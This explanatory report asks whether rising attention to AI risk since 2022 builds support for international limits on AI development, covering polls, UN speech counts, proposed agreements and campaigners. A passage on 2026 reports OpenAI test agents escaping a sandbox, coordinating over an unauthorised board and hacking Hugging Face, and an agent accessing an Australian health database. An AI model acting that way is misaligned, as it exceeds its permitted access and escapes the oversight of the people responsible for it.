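# Attention to AI risk and support for international limits on AI development

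## What attention, support and international limits mean here

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will do serious harm, either because people misuse it or because the systems themselves go wrong. An international limit on AI development is an agreement between two or more states to slow, pause, cap or forbid the building of more capable AI. It does not include rules on how people may use finished AI. By early December 2026 no two states had announced such a limit. Yet AI came up in 128 of 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's annual debate that September, while only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The question is whether this attention makes people and governments more willing to accept a limit.

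### The risks, and why a limit might have to be international

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a synthesis of the scientific evidence, groups AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to a summary by the policy institute IISD. Malicious use includes ordinary crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from unreliability to loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Systemic risks include the loss of jobs and human autonomy. AI developers who addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026 also warned that AI could concentrate power in too few hands, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

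Loss of control is the least familiar of these, and it is the main motive for the most drastic proposals. A modern AI system's behaviour depends on hundreds of billions of numbers set by an automated training process, rather than on code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can reliably predict from those numbers what the system will do in a new situation. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue that developers are therefore not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. (Since September 2026 the Trump administration has also used "super intelligence" for AI in general, so an American official who uses the term may only be referring to a chatbot.) Scher and colleagues work at the Machine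 Intelligence Research Institute and hold a stronger view than most researchers do. But they cite a 2023 survey of people at top AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

A government can deal with some of these harms at home, for example by retraining workers or breaking up a company. But a pathogen that someone designs with a foreign model still reaches its citizens, and so might an AI system that escapes control in another country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries paused together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The six-month estimate depends on the size of the American lead, which is disputed.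 Trump put it at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On that figure, the United States could pause alone for longer than Scher and colleagues think, though Trump drew the opposite conclusion and said the country would not be "putting on brakes".

Companies face the same problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares it to the game theory problem in which each player does better by racing, whatever the others do, yet all would rather slow down together than race together. In July 2026, 1,224 AI company employees signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which extended the point to countries (reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). An agreement is supposed to change these incentives, provided it includes verification, the means by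 which states check that others comply. The signatories wanted the US government to help develop verification tools but, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, did not ask any company to slow down yet.

Some people who fear AI would not wait for a treaty. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, demanded in *Statement* (2026) that every country immediately license AI developers and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. A country with a large enough market could do this alone. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, objected to the international route itself, telling the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Scher and colleagues concede that their own agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, exposing secrets to inspectors and creating some opportunities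 for authoritarian abuse.

### Attention, concern, priority, support and commitment

Attention is how much people report on, search for and talk about a subject, whatever they say about it, so a speech that mocks AI doom counts. Concern is the belief that AI may do serious harm, as measured by survey answers. Priority is how much the issue weighs against other issues when people vote or governments act. Political scientists call this "salience", but they also use that word for attention from important actors. *Political Ideology and Issue Importance* distinguishes the two meanings throughout, and this report uses "priority" and "attention" to keep them separate. Support is people's approval of a particular rule when they are asked about it. Commitment is what a state has agreed to with other states.

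Priority is hard to measure. Pollsters usually ask people to name the most important problem facing the country. Good Authority, a political science site, gives the example that an unusually hot summer or a run of wildfires can lead people to put aside their worries about crime or health care, even though nothing has happened to ease them. So if few people name AI, that does not prove that concern about it has gone away. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, compared that question with one about the most important "issue" and got nearly the same answers, which mostly reflected how bad a problem looked at the time. They concluded that an effective measure "remains elusive".

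The UN debate of September 2026 shows that attention, concern, priority, support and commitment can occur separately. Trump gave AI attention without concern. The week before, Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'* quoted him calling the threat that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX". He also gave AI priority, but his priority was to win. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quoted his speech: "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." French President Emmanuel Macron was worried enough to want independent audits of AI models, yet said that France would join the race to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Secretary-General António Guterres supported "responsible pacing" but could not commit any state to it. Within days, Trump made a small commitment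 despite having just dismissed the concern, agreeing with Chinese President Xi Jinping to set up a channel for AI incidents.

### The chain from attention to commitment

Anyone who expects attention to end in an international limit is relying on six claims, usually without spelling them out.

1. Attention raises concern. The best evidence would be an experiment in which researchers show news about AI risk to some people, picked at random, and those people are still more worried weeks later than the rest. Trends are weaker evidence, since worried readers may draw the coverage and not the other way round. If coverage multiplied while answers to an identical question stayed flat, the claim would be in trouble.

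2. Concern raises support for limits. Worried people should back limits more than relaxed people do, and prefer them to milder remedies. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, and found that those who see AI as riskier lean further towards safety over innovation. That fits the claim without settling it, because a worried person may want strict testing and no pause at all.

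3. That support extends to international limits. Majorities would have to prefer a shared rule to a national one or to none, above all in the United States and China, where most frontier development happens. Enthusiasm in countries with no frontier developers to restrain counts for less.

4. It survives the fear that a rival gains. To test this, pollsters have to put the rival into the question. Suppose Americans accept a limit only if China does too. That is conditional cooperation, willingness to accept a limit provided that others accept it, and it does not refute the claim, since an international limit is exactly the case in which others accept. What would refute it is people turning the limit down even then, because they expect the other side to cheat.

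5. Politicians respond. Their positions and votes should move after public opinion moves. Butler, Walgrave and colleagues found that politicians read public opinion more accurately on issues they think matter to voters, but not necessarily on those that actually do. Broad support with low priority may therefore never reach them. Large majorities that last for years while nothing moves in any legislature would count against this claim.

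6. States commit. Only an agreed text with a real limit in it would confirm this. Its absence in December 2026 refutes little, because treaties take years.

If each of the six claims had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance of all six being true would be only about 26%. But a treaty could also come about in other ways. Leaders might agree to one after an accident, or they might be persuaded by elites, meaning people with unusual influence on policy, such as politicians, officials, AI company leaders, leading scientists, prominent commentators and religious leaders. A treaty would therefore not by itself prove that public attention had caused it.

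### Five levels of commitment

An international agreement on AI can be anything from a phone line between governments to a ban, so it helps to sort agreements by how much they constrain what states and companies do.

1. Dialogue. In September 2026 the United States and China established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, according to the White House fact sheet in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

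2. Sharing information on incidents. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on at the same summit belongs here. Much depends on details that were still missing before their November meeting, such as what counts as an "incident" and who sits at each end, as an investor, Stephen Wu, remarked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

3. Common testing standards. The example is a demand and not yet an agreement. Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on September 21, 2026, and 22 political leaders endorsed it. It binds nobody, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) found the United States, China, Britain and France missing from the list.

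4. Banned uses. In November Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. That is how US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, adding that it had "nothing to do with competition".

5. Limits on development. This level exists only in drafts. Scher and colleagues would forbid any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Some models that developers had already released by 2025 took about four or five times the upper figure. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this does not exist. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, speaking before the November meeting, called an arms control treaty for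 AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Only the fifth level limits development itself. Under the other four, a company may train as large a model as it can pay for. Some cases are borderline. For example, a testing standard becomes a limit if developers must stop when their models fail. The leaders behind the September call also want UN members to explore creating an institution to bring governments together when AI systems cross set capability thresholds, but bringing them together would not in itself stop development.

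States need not move through the levels in order. The United States and China agreed to ban one use of AI, but on testing, Bessent expected them only to "exchange best practices". Some announcements can't be assigned to a level yet. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that Trump returned from the November meeting with a promise of "joint guardrails" on AI but no details.

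The levels also apply to specific proposals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the Security Council for incident reporting, common testing standards and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, which are levels two to four. OpenAI had already made a level-five proposal in June, for an international body that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed", as quoted by Gizmodo.

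### How to read a poll

Most of the evidence on concern and support comes from polls. In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Many online polls instead use opt-in panels, which are cheaper and consist of people who signed up to answer surveys. Pollsters weight the answers so that the sample resembles the population. If graduates make up 50% of a sample but 40% of the country, each graduate counts as 0.8 of a person and everyone else as 1.2.

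Weighting makes a poll's results less precise. A sample's figure should fall within the margin of error of the true figure 95 times in 100. For a simple random sample of n people and an answer near 50%, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 / n). The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is based on a sample of 1,007 likely US voters, for which the formula gives ±3.1 percentage points. The institute, a think tank that polls on AI, stated ±4.2. The margin is proportional to the square root of the variance, so weighting must have multiplied the variance by (4.2 / 3.1)², or about 1.8. The poll is therefore roughly as precise as a simple random sample of 545 people.

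Reporting the larger margin of error is more candid. The polling firm Langer Research Associates warns that many published polls leave out this inflation, so a suspiciously small margin may only mean that the pollster didn't account for it. Estimates for subgroups are even less precise. In an example from the American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a subgroup of 200 people within a sample of 1,000 has a margin of ±6.9 points.

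All this accounts only for chance. The institute's respondents came from opt-in panels, and AAPOR holds that the margin of sampling error does not apply to opt-in polls. Weighting can correct for having too few graduates, but not for unmeasured differences between panel members and people outside the panels, such as being more at ease with technology.

Wording can change a poll's result much more than sampling does. Many polls ask whether people agree or disagree with a statement, and less educated and less informed respondents tend to agree regardless of what the statement says, according to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*. Pew recommends a forced choice between stated alternatives. The two formats are likely to produce very different results on AI policy, which is so new that many respondents have never thought about the proposal before.

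Mentioning a downside in the question also affects support. In January 2003, Pew found that 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. A question about pausing AI that doesn't mention China, or the medical advances a pause might delay, is like the first version. Listing possible answers has a similar effect when polls measure priorities. After the 2008 election, 58% of voters chose the economy as their main issue from a list of five, while only 35% of those who had to answer in their own words mentioned it. A poll that lists AI as an option will find more people who care about it than one that asks an open-ended question.

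A sponsor with a cause can also slant a poll without faking anything, by choosing which questions to ask, how to word them and which answer to put in the headline. The AI Policy Institute wrote its own questionnaire but published the full wording, so readers can judge the questions. When sponsors with opposite aims get similar figures from similar questions, those figures deserve more trust than they would from either poll alone.

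## How attention to AI risk has grown since 2022

Counts of attention to AI have risen steeply since 2022, in one case more than twentyfold. Most of them cover AI in general and give a president's promise to build an AI hub the same weight as a president's warning of extinction, so they overstate how much people talk about the risks.

### What the counts measure

The best-known series counts mentions of AI in speeches at the UN General Assembly's annual debate. In his closing speech in 2026, the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said that 128 delegations had mentioned AI, up from 5 "four years ago". *AI at UNGA* (SDGCounting and Kickert, 2026) dates the earlier figure to 2022. Diplo, a foundation that trains diplomats, separately found that 39 speeches mentioned AI in 2023. The UN's staff may have counted mentions differently from Diplo, so comparing 39 with 128 gives only a rough idea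 of the growth.

Counting speeches that mention AI also treats a speech with one sentence on AI the same as a speech entirely about it. Diplo found that 94 speakers mentioned a digital subject in 2023, but all digital subjects made up only 2.51% of the words.

Rahman added that more delegations had raised AI than climate change or human rights, according to Shang's *第81届联合国大会一般性辩论闭幕* (2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. But the next day Rahman's spokesperson gave a preliminary count in which 122 countries mentioned AI and nearly three-quarters of all speeches mentioned climate, according to Anews' *60% of leaders mention AI at UN General Assembly speech* (2026). Three-quarters of the 194 speeches is about 145, which would put climate well ahead. Perhaps one count defined climate speeches more broadly, but either way, the claim that AI has overtaken climate at the UN is unreliable.

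It is harder to say how many of the 128 were worried about AI. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) quoted Rahman as saying that many delegations framed AI as a question of governance, including who designs it and who benefits. The count therefore includes ministers who fear being shut out of AI as well as those who fear AI itself, and it also includes Trump, who dismissed the danger. The 2023 speeches were just as mixed. *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI*, a collection of the relevant passages, shows that only some leaders spoke about existential risk. Israel and the UK wanted serious global action, while Malta dismissed the idea.

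Counts of AI mentions in legislatures also don't separate debates about loss of control from debates about AI in hospitals. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) searched the legislative records of 75 countries and territories for the words "artificial intelligence" and counted each session once, however often the words came up. Spain accounted for 314 of the 1,889 sessions in 2024. The UK had the second-highest total since 2016, with 710. For the United States, the report also searched committee reports and found 136 mentions in the 2023–24 Congress, up 83.8% from the previous Congress.

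Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) measures congressional attention differently, by counting witnesses at hearings about AI. This count depends on how many hearings committee chairs hold and whom they invite. Industry supplied 13% of the witnesses in the 2017–18 Congress and 37% in the one that began in 2025, while the share of academics fell from 26% to 15%. Some of the growth in the number of witnesses therefore comes from companies putting their case to politicians, and they may or may not discuss AI's dangers.

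*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) separates mentions of AI risk in companies' annual reports from other mentions of AI. In 2020, only 28 reports mentioned AI risk, or 2.8% of those collected. By 2025, 643 did, or 41.2%. The collection of reports also grew, so the share is a better measure than the count. In 2025, 56.1% of reports contained a general or ambiguous mention of AI, so a plain keyword search could substantially overstate attention to AI risk. But companies write these reports for shareholders, and the risk they have in mind may be a lawsuit or a competitor that uses AI better than they do.

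Most of the good evidence on news coverage is about the first surge. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) cites five studies that found a sharp increase in coverage of AI. Databases of AI incidents are a rough substitute for later years, since their compilers rely heavily on press reports. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to HaystackID's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*. The increase could mean that AI did more harm, or that journalists became more willing to write about it.

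Internet searches come closest to showing what is on the public's mind, but many studies of them come from companies seeking publicity. The News International's *AI anxiety rankings* describes one by the firm VIP-Grinders, which reported that Americans searched for "AI in healthcare" about 250,000 times a year, AI taking over the world roughly a third as often, and "superintelligence" 45,600 times. The study's totals for California, New York, Texas, Vermont and Wyoming add up to more than its total for the whole country, so the figures can't all be right. The ranking still suggests that people who look up AI are often not thinking about catastrophe.

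The table sets out the yearly figures, with a dash where there is no comparable one.

| What is counted | Subject | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches in the UN general debate | AI in general | 5 | 39 | – | – | 128 |
| Legislative sessions in 75 places | AI in general | – | 1,557 | 1,889 | – | – |
| Witnesses at AI hearings in the US Congress | AI in general | 18 | 131 | – | 102 | – |
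| Share of company annual reports | AI risk | 4.8% | 9.8% | – | 41.2% | – |
| Entries in the AI Incident Database | Reported harm | – | – | 233 | 362 | – |

### ChatGPT and the spring of 2023

The first surge in attention began at the end of November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which anyone with an internet connection could try. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found a massive increase in news about AI afterwards, including in outlets that had previously given it little space. Coverage also became more cautious and at times alarmist, presenting AI more often as a danger and less often as a solution to other problems.

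Elites mostly followed the public. Well-known scientists and company leaders signed public warnings in March and May 2023, four and six months after ChatGPT's release. The number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose about sevenfold that year. In September, AP's *AI is on the world's mind* described AI as a hot topic at a UN gathering where it had barely come up a few years earlier. Diplo also attributed the jump in speeches mentioning AI to public interest after ChatGPT. Companies reacted less. The share of annual reports that mentioned AI risk only doubled, though most of those reports covered financial years that ended in 2022, so companies had just a few months to take ChatGPT into account.

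Some experts were worried about AI long before ChatGPT. After its release, many more people listened to them, but didn't necessarily share their worst fears. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of argumentative articles in the Swedish press, found more emphasis on short-term risks after ChatGPT. Long-term risk featured much less than it seemed to among American AI developers and computer scientists. Academics led the debate, and politicians who joined in tended to write about short-term risks or take a neutral tone.

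### The quieter 2024

Climate, development and the wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Sudan dominated the week at the UN in September 2024, although AI was also a key topic, according to Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence at 2024 United Nations*. Surasky (2024), who covered the speeches on a personal blog, noted that the Assembly's president did not mention AI. Two years later, Rahman called AI a central topic.

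Legislators' attention to AI still grew in 2024, when the number of sessions that mentioned it rose by a fifth. Members of the US Congress proposed 221 bills on AI, up from 171, and state legislatures passed 131, up from 49. Much of this activity concerned what people were already doing with AI. For example, five states had laws against AI deepfakes in elections before 2024, and twelve more adopted similar rules that year. In December, the UN Security Council discussed the use of AI in war. Attention to AI can therefore grow while attention to the dangers of more capable AI stays the same, and a keyword count would show only the growth.

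The share of company reports that mentioned AI risk more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. Such a large rise is hard to reconcile with a general loss of interest in risk, although it may have more to do with lawyers and auditors than with fear of superintelligence.

### The autumn of 2025

The 2025 surge in attention is harder to see in the numbers, but it had at least two sources. In August, a teenager's suicide after conversations with an AI companion drew wide coverage, and US lawmakers and regulators began to look harder at chatbots' safeguards for children. The public, or at least the press, acted before politicians did. In October, elites acted first, when prominent scientists signed a call to prohibit superintelligence for the time being. *Day 3 of the 2025 United Nations General Assembly* (Chan, 2025) described AI as "joining the list of big and complex global challenges" at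 the Assembly, which met between these two events.

Search data for 2025 are weak evidence of growing attention to AI risk. Cybernews' *AI-Related Anxiety Is Rising in the U.S* (2025) reported that Americans' search interest in all kinds of AI worries rose between January and October. The steepest rise it gave for "control and regulation", 256%, came between late May and late June. But that category included the search term "is ai legal", which people might use for reasons unrelated to AI risk, such as checking whether they can use a chatbot for homework.

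Incident reports suggest that attention kept rising into the winter. A monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, logged 435 reports in January 2026, compared with a six-month average of 326. But Congress was less active on AI in 2025 than in 2023, hearing from about a fifth fewer witnesses.

### The incidents and warnings of 2026

According to a June account by the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations in April 2026 because the model was skilled at hacking. This was a warning about what a model could do, and in July some models did something their developer had not intended.

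OpenAI was testing a group of autonomous AI agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, when they broke out of a test environment meant to isolate them from the outside world. The agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board, then hacked Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data. The UN's scientific panel on AI described the episode in a September brief on the risks of misaligned agents, the Center on International Cooperation reported. The agents clearly acted against human intentions, but whether this was a full loss of control depends on how easily people could have stopped them.

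On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic and posted on X that people who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". RadarOnline's *AI Could 'Kill Us All' by 2030, Whistleblower Warns* (2026) reported that Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman, had appealed to Congress by the next day. The post had 164.8 million views within days, according to Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'*. X counts a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, so fewer people than that saw it. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, said that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% (Abraham and Kalia, 2026, *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could kill all humans*).

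On September 12 Amodei called for a slowdown, and the heads of rival companies backed the call. On September 14 Bilal Chughtai, who had left Google DeepMind in July, published a similar warning and cited the Hugging Face attack as proof that AI could escape human control. AFP's *Ex-Google worker adds to AI alarm* (2026) credited Coxon with the renewed focus on safety. It also quoted Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who called the predictions irresponsible and "not grounded on science".

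The General Assembly's debate opened on September 22, just after Guterres had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats. On September 23, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The disclosure can only have added to an existing surge of alarm, because Coxon's post was already two weeks old and the leaders' speeches had begun. Even so, the incident is often cited alongside the Hugging Face attack as a cause.

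One man's resignation apparently prompted more people to search for "will AI kill us all?" than the July attack, in which real AI agents escaped. Those searches rose by more than 5,000% in September compared with August, according to Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de IA?*. Few people can have been typing that question in August, even though the attack had already happened.

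However, the figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Google Trends labels any rise above 5,000% a "breakout" without giving the exact amount, and it does not show the initial number of searches. A rise from 20 searches a day to 1,100 would qualify. The phrase is also close to Coxon's own words, so people may have been looking for the post. The same article reported that searches for "what do you need to survive" rose by 1,026%, but these figures came from a report by Nibble, a learning app. A historian who works with Nibble thought that some of the interest in survival skills was nostalgia for a simpler life.

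In 2026, elites acted before the public did. AI company employees signed their open letter in July, six weeks before Coxon's post, and the public reacted within days of a warning from inside the industry. In 2023, the public had access to the technology months before most politicians said anything about it. Searches and speeches have no common scale, and the speeches come only once a year, so these series can't be used to work out how much more one group responded than the other. It's also unclear how much of the rise from 39 speeches to 128 happened in September 2026. Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026) attributed AI's prominence there to the incidents and the insiders' warnings, but part of the rise may have come in 2024 and 2025.

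### Does alarm about AI fade?

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that public interest in many domestic problems goes through a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". At first, some experts are alarmed by a problem but the public isn't paying attention. Then a dramatic event makes people notice, and they are both alarmed and confident that society can fix it. In the third stage, they discover what fixing it would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements that cause it. In the fourth, interest declines as people get discouraged, feel threatened or grow bored, and a newer problem takes over. In the last stage, the problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but still more than before the cycle began, partly because the agencies and programmes set up during the alarm keep working.

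Downs thought the problems likely to go through this cycle had three features: most people suffer from the problem much less than some minority does, the arrangements behind it bring large benefits to a majority or a powerful minority, and it isn't exciting enough to hold an audience for long.

The years from 2022 to 2025 fit Downs's issue-attention cycle fairly well. Experts worried first, and ChatGPT was the dramatic event that drew wider attention. After the 2023 peak, the number of congressional witnesses fell by 22% but remained more than five times the 2022 figure, much as Downs would predict. Discussion also turned to the burdens of regulation. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required safety tests for frontier models, arguing that its standards were excessive. In 2025 Colorado delayed key parts of its AI law, and Texas removed most duties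 on private companies from its AI bill before passing it. Generative AI also has many beneficiaries, having reached 53% of the population within three years.

In September 2026 the third stage seemed to start almost at once, after Coxon suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities might be necessary. In replies that RadarOnline collected, people asked whether Coxon wanted China to gain the upper hand and whether readers wanted their parents to die while progress stood still. These are the costs that Downs had in mind. Polls are a better guide than a few hostile replies to whether many people share these objections.

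But the cycle doesn't easily explain the size of the second wave. Downs allowed for revivals, but AI comes up in more than three times as many UN speeches in this one as during the original alarm, which looks more like growth. The share of companies reporting AI risk also rose, when the theory would predict a slump. The most likely reason is that AI keeps changing. The problems Downs wrote about, such as pollution and poverty, changed little over decades, so the news about them got stale. AI developers release more capable systems every few months, and in 2026 some of those systems did things that had previously been hypothetical. Downs also expected interest in the environment to fade more slowly than usual because pollution threatened nearly everyone, and if the most serious warnings about AI are right, its danger wouldn't be confined to a minority either.

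Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) go further in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and argue that the perceived cost of losing control of AI has been rising since 2023. In their model of two rival powers, each state pauses out of self-interest once it thinks that cost is high enough. Their evidence is a series of open letters, government actions and polls, all of which suggest growing concern. But a list of such events will look like a rising trend unless it also includes the months when nothing happened. Two of the paper's authors, including Aguirre, also work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised some of the letters on the list. The events of the summer and autumn, after the paper came out in May 2026, do support its argument.

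One could defend Downs's theory by treating the concerns of 2023 (chatbots, fake images and jobs) and 2026 (agents that act on their own) as two issues, each of which might rise and fall separately. That is fair, but it makes the theory very hard to refute. Downs gave no timetable, so any drop in attention confirms the cycle and any rise can be called a revival or a new issue.

The better test is whether people lose interest when they see what a remedy would require them to give up. That test has hardly begun. No international limit on AI development has taken effect, so nobody has yet had to do without a better model because of one. The September surge was also less than three months old in early December. If AI comes up in as many speeches at the September 2027 debate as during the surge, after a year of serious argument about what people would give up in a slowdown, that would be strong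 evidence against the cycle. A return to about 39 speeches, with no treaty and no drop in the number of incidents, would be strong evidence for it.

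## Who calls for limits and who opposes them

Proposed limits on AI development differ in what people would have to give up. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants developers to wait two or three months before using a new model to help build its successor, while Senator Bernie Sanders wants to outlaw superintelligence. A person could easily accept one proposal and reject the other, as Amodei does.

### Who wants limits

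Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio gave calls for limits on AI their scientific standing. They won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for research on the neural networks behind modern AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report. They contribute mostly their reputation, since they can't stop anyone from training a model. They also have less to gain from regulation than a company does, although Bengio helps run LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safer AI and would have more time to do so in a slowdown. But Yann LeCun, who shared the prize with them, dismisses the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

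Campaign groups collected such names into public appeals. The Future of Life Institute organised two of the largest, in March 2023 and October 2025. It is unusually rich for a campaign group because Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it tokens worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021. The institute donates to the publisher of the news site Transformer, as the site disclosed in *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, wrote the extinction statement of May 2023. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, also advises Elon Musk's company xAI.

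Other groups have narrower roles. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) produced the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and its president, Nate Soares, has argued the case on Tucker Carlson's show. The AI Policy Institute commissions polls. ControlAI, a British group, lobbies legislators for binding rules. PauseAI organises volunteers and street protests for a treaty that would halt frontier training. None of these groups sells AI, but they depend on donors who worry about it, so they have their own interest in keeping people alarmed.

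Religious leaders can reach people who would never read an open letter from computer scientists. Soon after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that AI posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour, a concern closer to worry about work than to fear of extinction. Paolo Benanti, whom Transformer described as the Pope's AI adviser, signed the superintelligence statement that October, as did Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early supporter of Trump. Their signatures don't commit a church to anything, but they make it harder to dismiss the cause as a niche Californian concern.

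The politicians are a more unusual mix. Sanders called for a moratorium on data-centre construction before proposing to ban superintelligence. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, signed the same statement as Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Sanders and Bannon were due to appear together at a "pro-human" event in the autumn of 2026, according to The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026). On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun recalled that the left used to distrust AI safety researchers as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe as the companies, and credited Sanders with persuading many people that the risk wasn't a marketing invention. Sun also thought that anger about data centres came first and the safety warnings later merged with it. The resulting coalition is large but may not be stable, because someone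 who joined over an electricity bill may lose interest when the data centre goes elsewhere.

AI company staff know the most about the technology, and they have jobs and often shares to lose. On the day "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, 267 of its 1,134 signatories withheld their names, according to a copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Some of the companies' most senior people signed openly, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

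### What the appeals ask for

The March 2023 letter called on all AI labs to stop training models stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. No leading lab paused. Musk signed the letter, then announced his own AI company four months later. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had not signed the pause letter, but all three signed this statement, which did not require them to do anything.

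Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and the American group The Future Society, run the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which they launched at the UN in September 2025 with a research centre at Berkeley. A red line is a ban on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The signatories urged governments to agree on such lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The call launched with more than 200 signatories, including ten Nobel laureates, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The number later passed 300. Unusually for a Western appeal, it has substantial Chinese support, including from the AI developer Z.ai and a former president of Baidu.

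The organisers did not endorse any particular red line. Most of their examples would ban certain uses of AI, such as letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons. A few would limit development, including a ban on building systems that can significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. The organisers suggested only that states might, by the end of 2026, start a UN resolution or issue a ministerial statement opening treaty negotiations. By early December that year, governments had not reached the enforceable agreement that the signatories wanted.

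The superintelligence statement of October 2025 was blunter, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Over 50,000 people had signed when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* covered it. "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026, was milder, and its signatories asked only for the means to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that those he had spoken to "don't want a pause", only the option of one, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

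| Appeal | Demand | Signatories | International limit on development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six-month halt to training models stronger than GPT-4 | Over 30,000, including Bengio and Musk | No treaty; labs or governments would act |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | Hundreds of scientists and company leaders | No |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | International agreement on prohibitions by end of 2026 | Over 300 prominent people and 90 organisations | Possibly; the content is open |
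| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibition until there is scientific consensus and public support | Over 50,000 | A limit, but no mention of who imposes it |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US support for an international effort to build pacing tools | 1,324 AI company employees | Only the means for one |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Evaluators inside companies, then coordination among democracies, then with China | Amodei; other company heads expressed support | Yes, as a last step |
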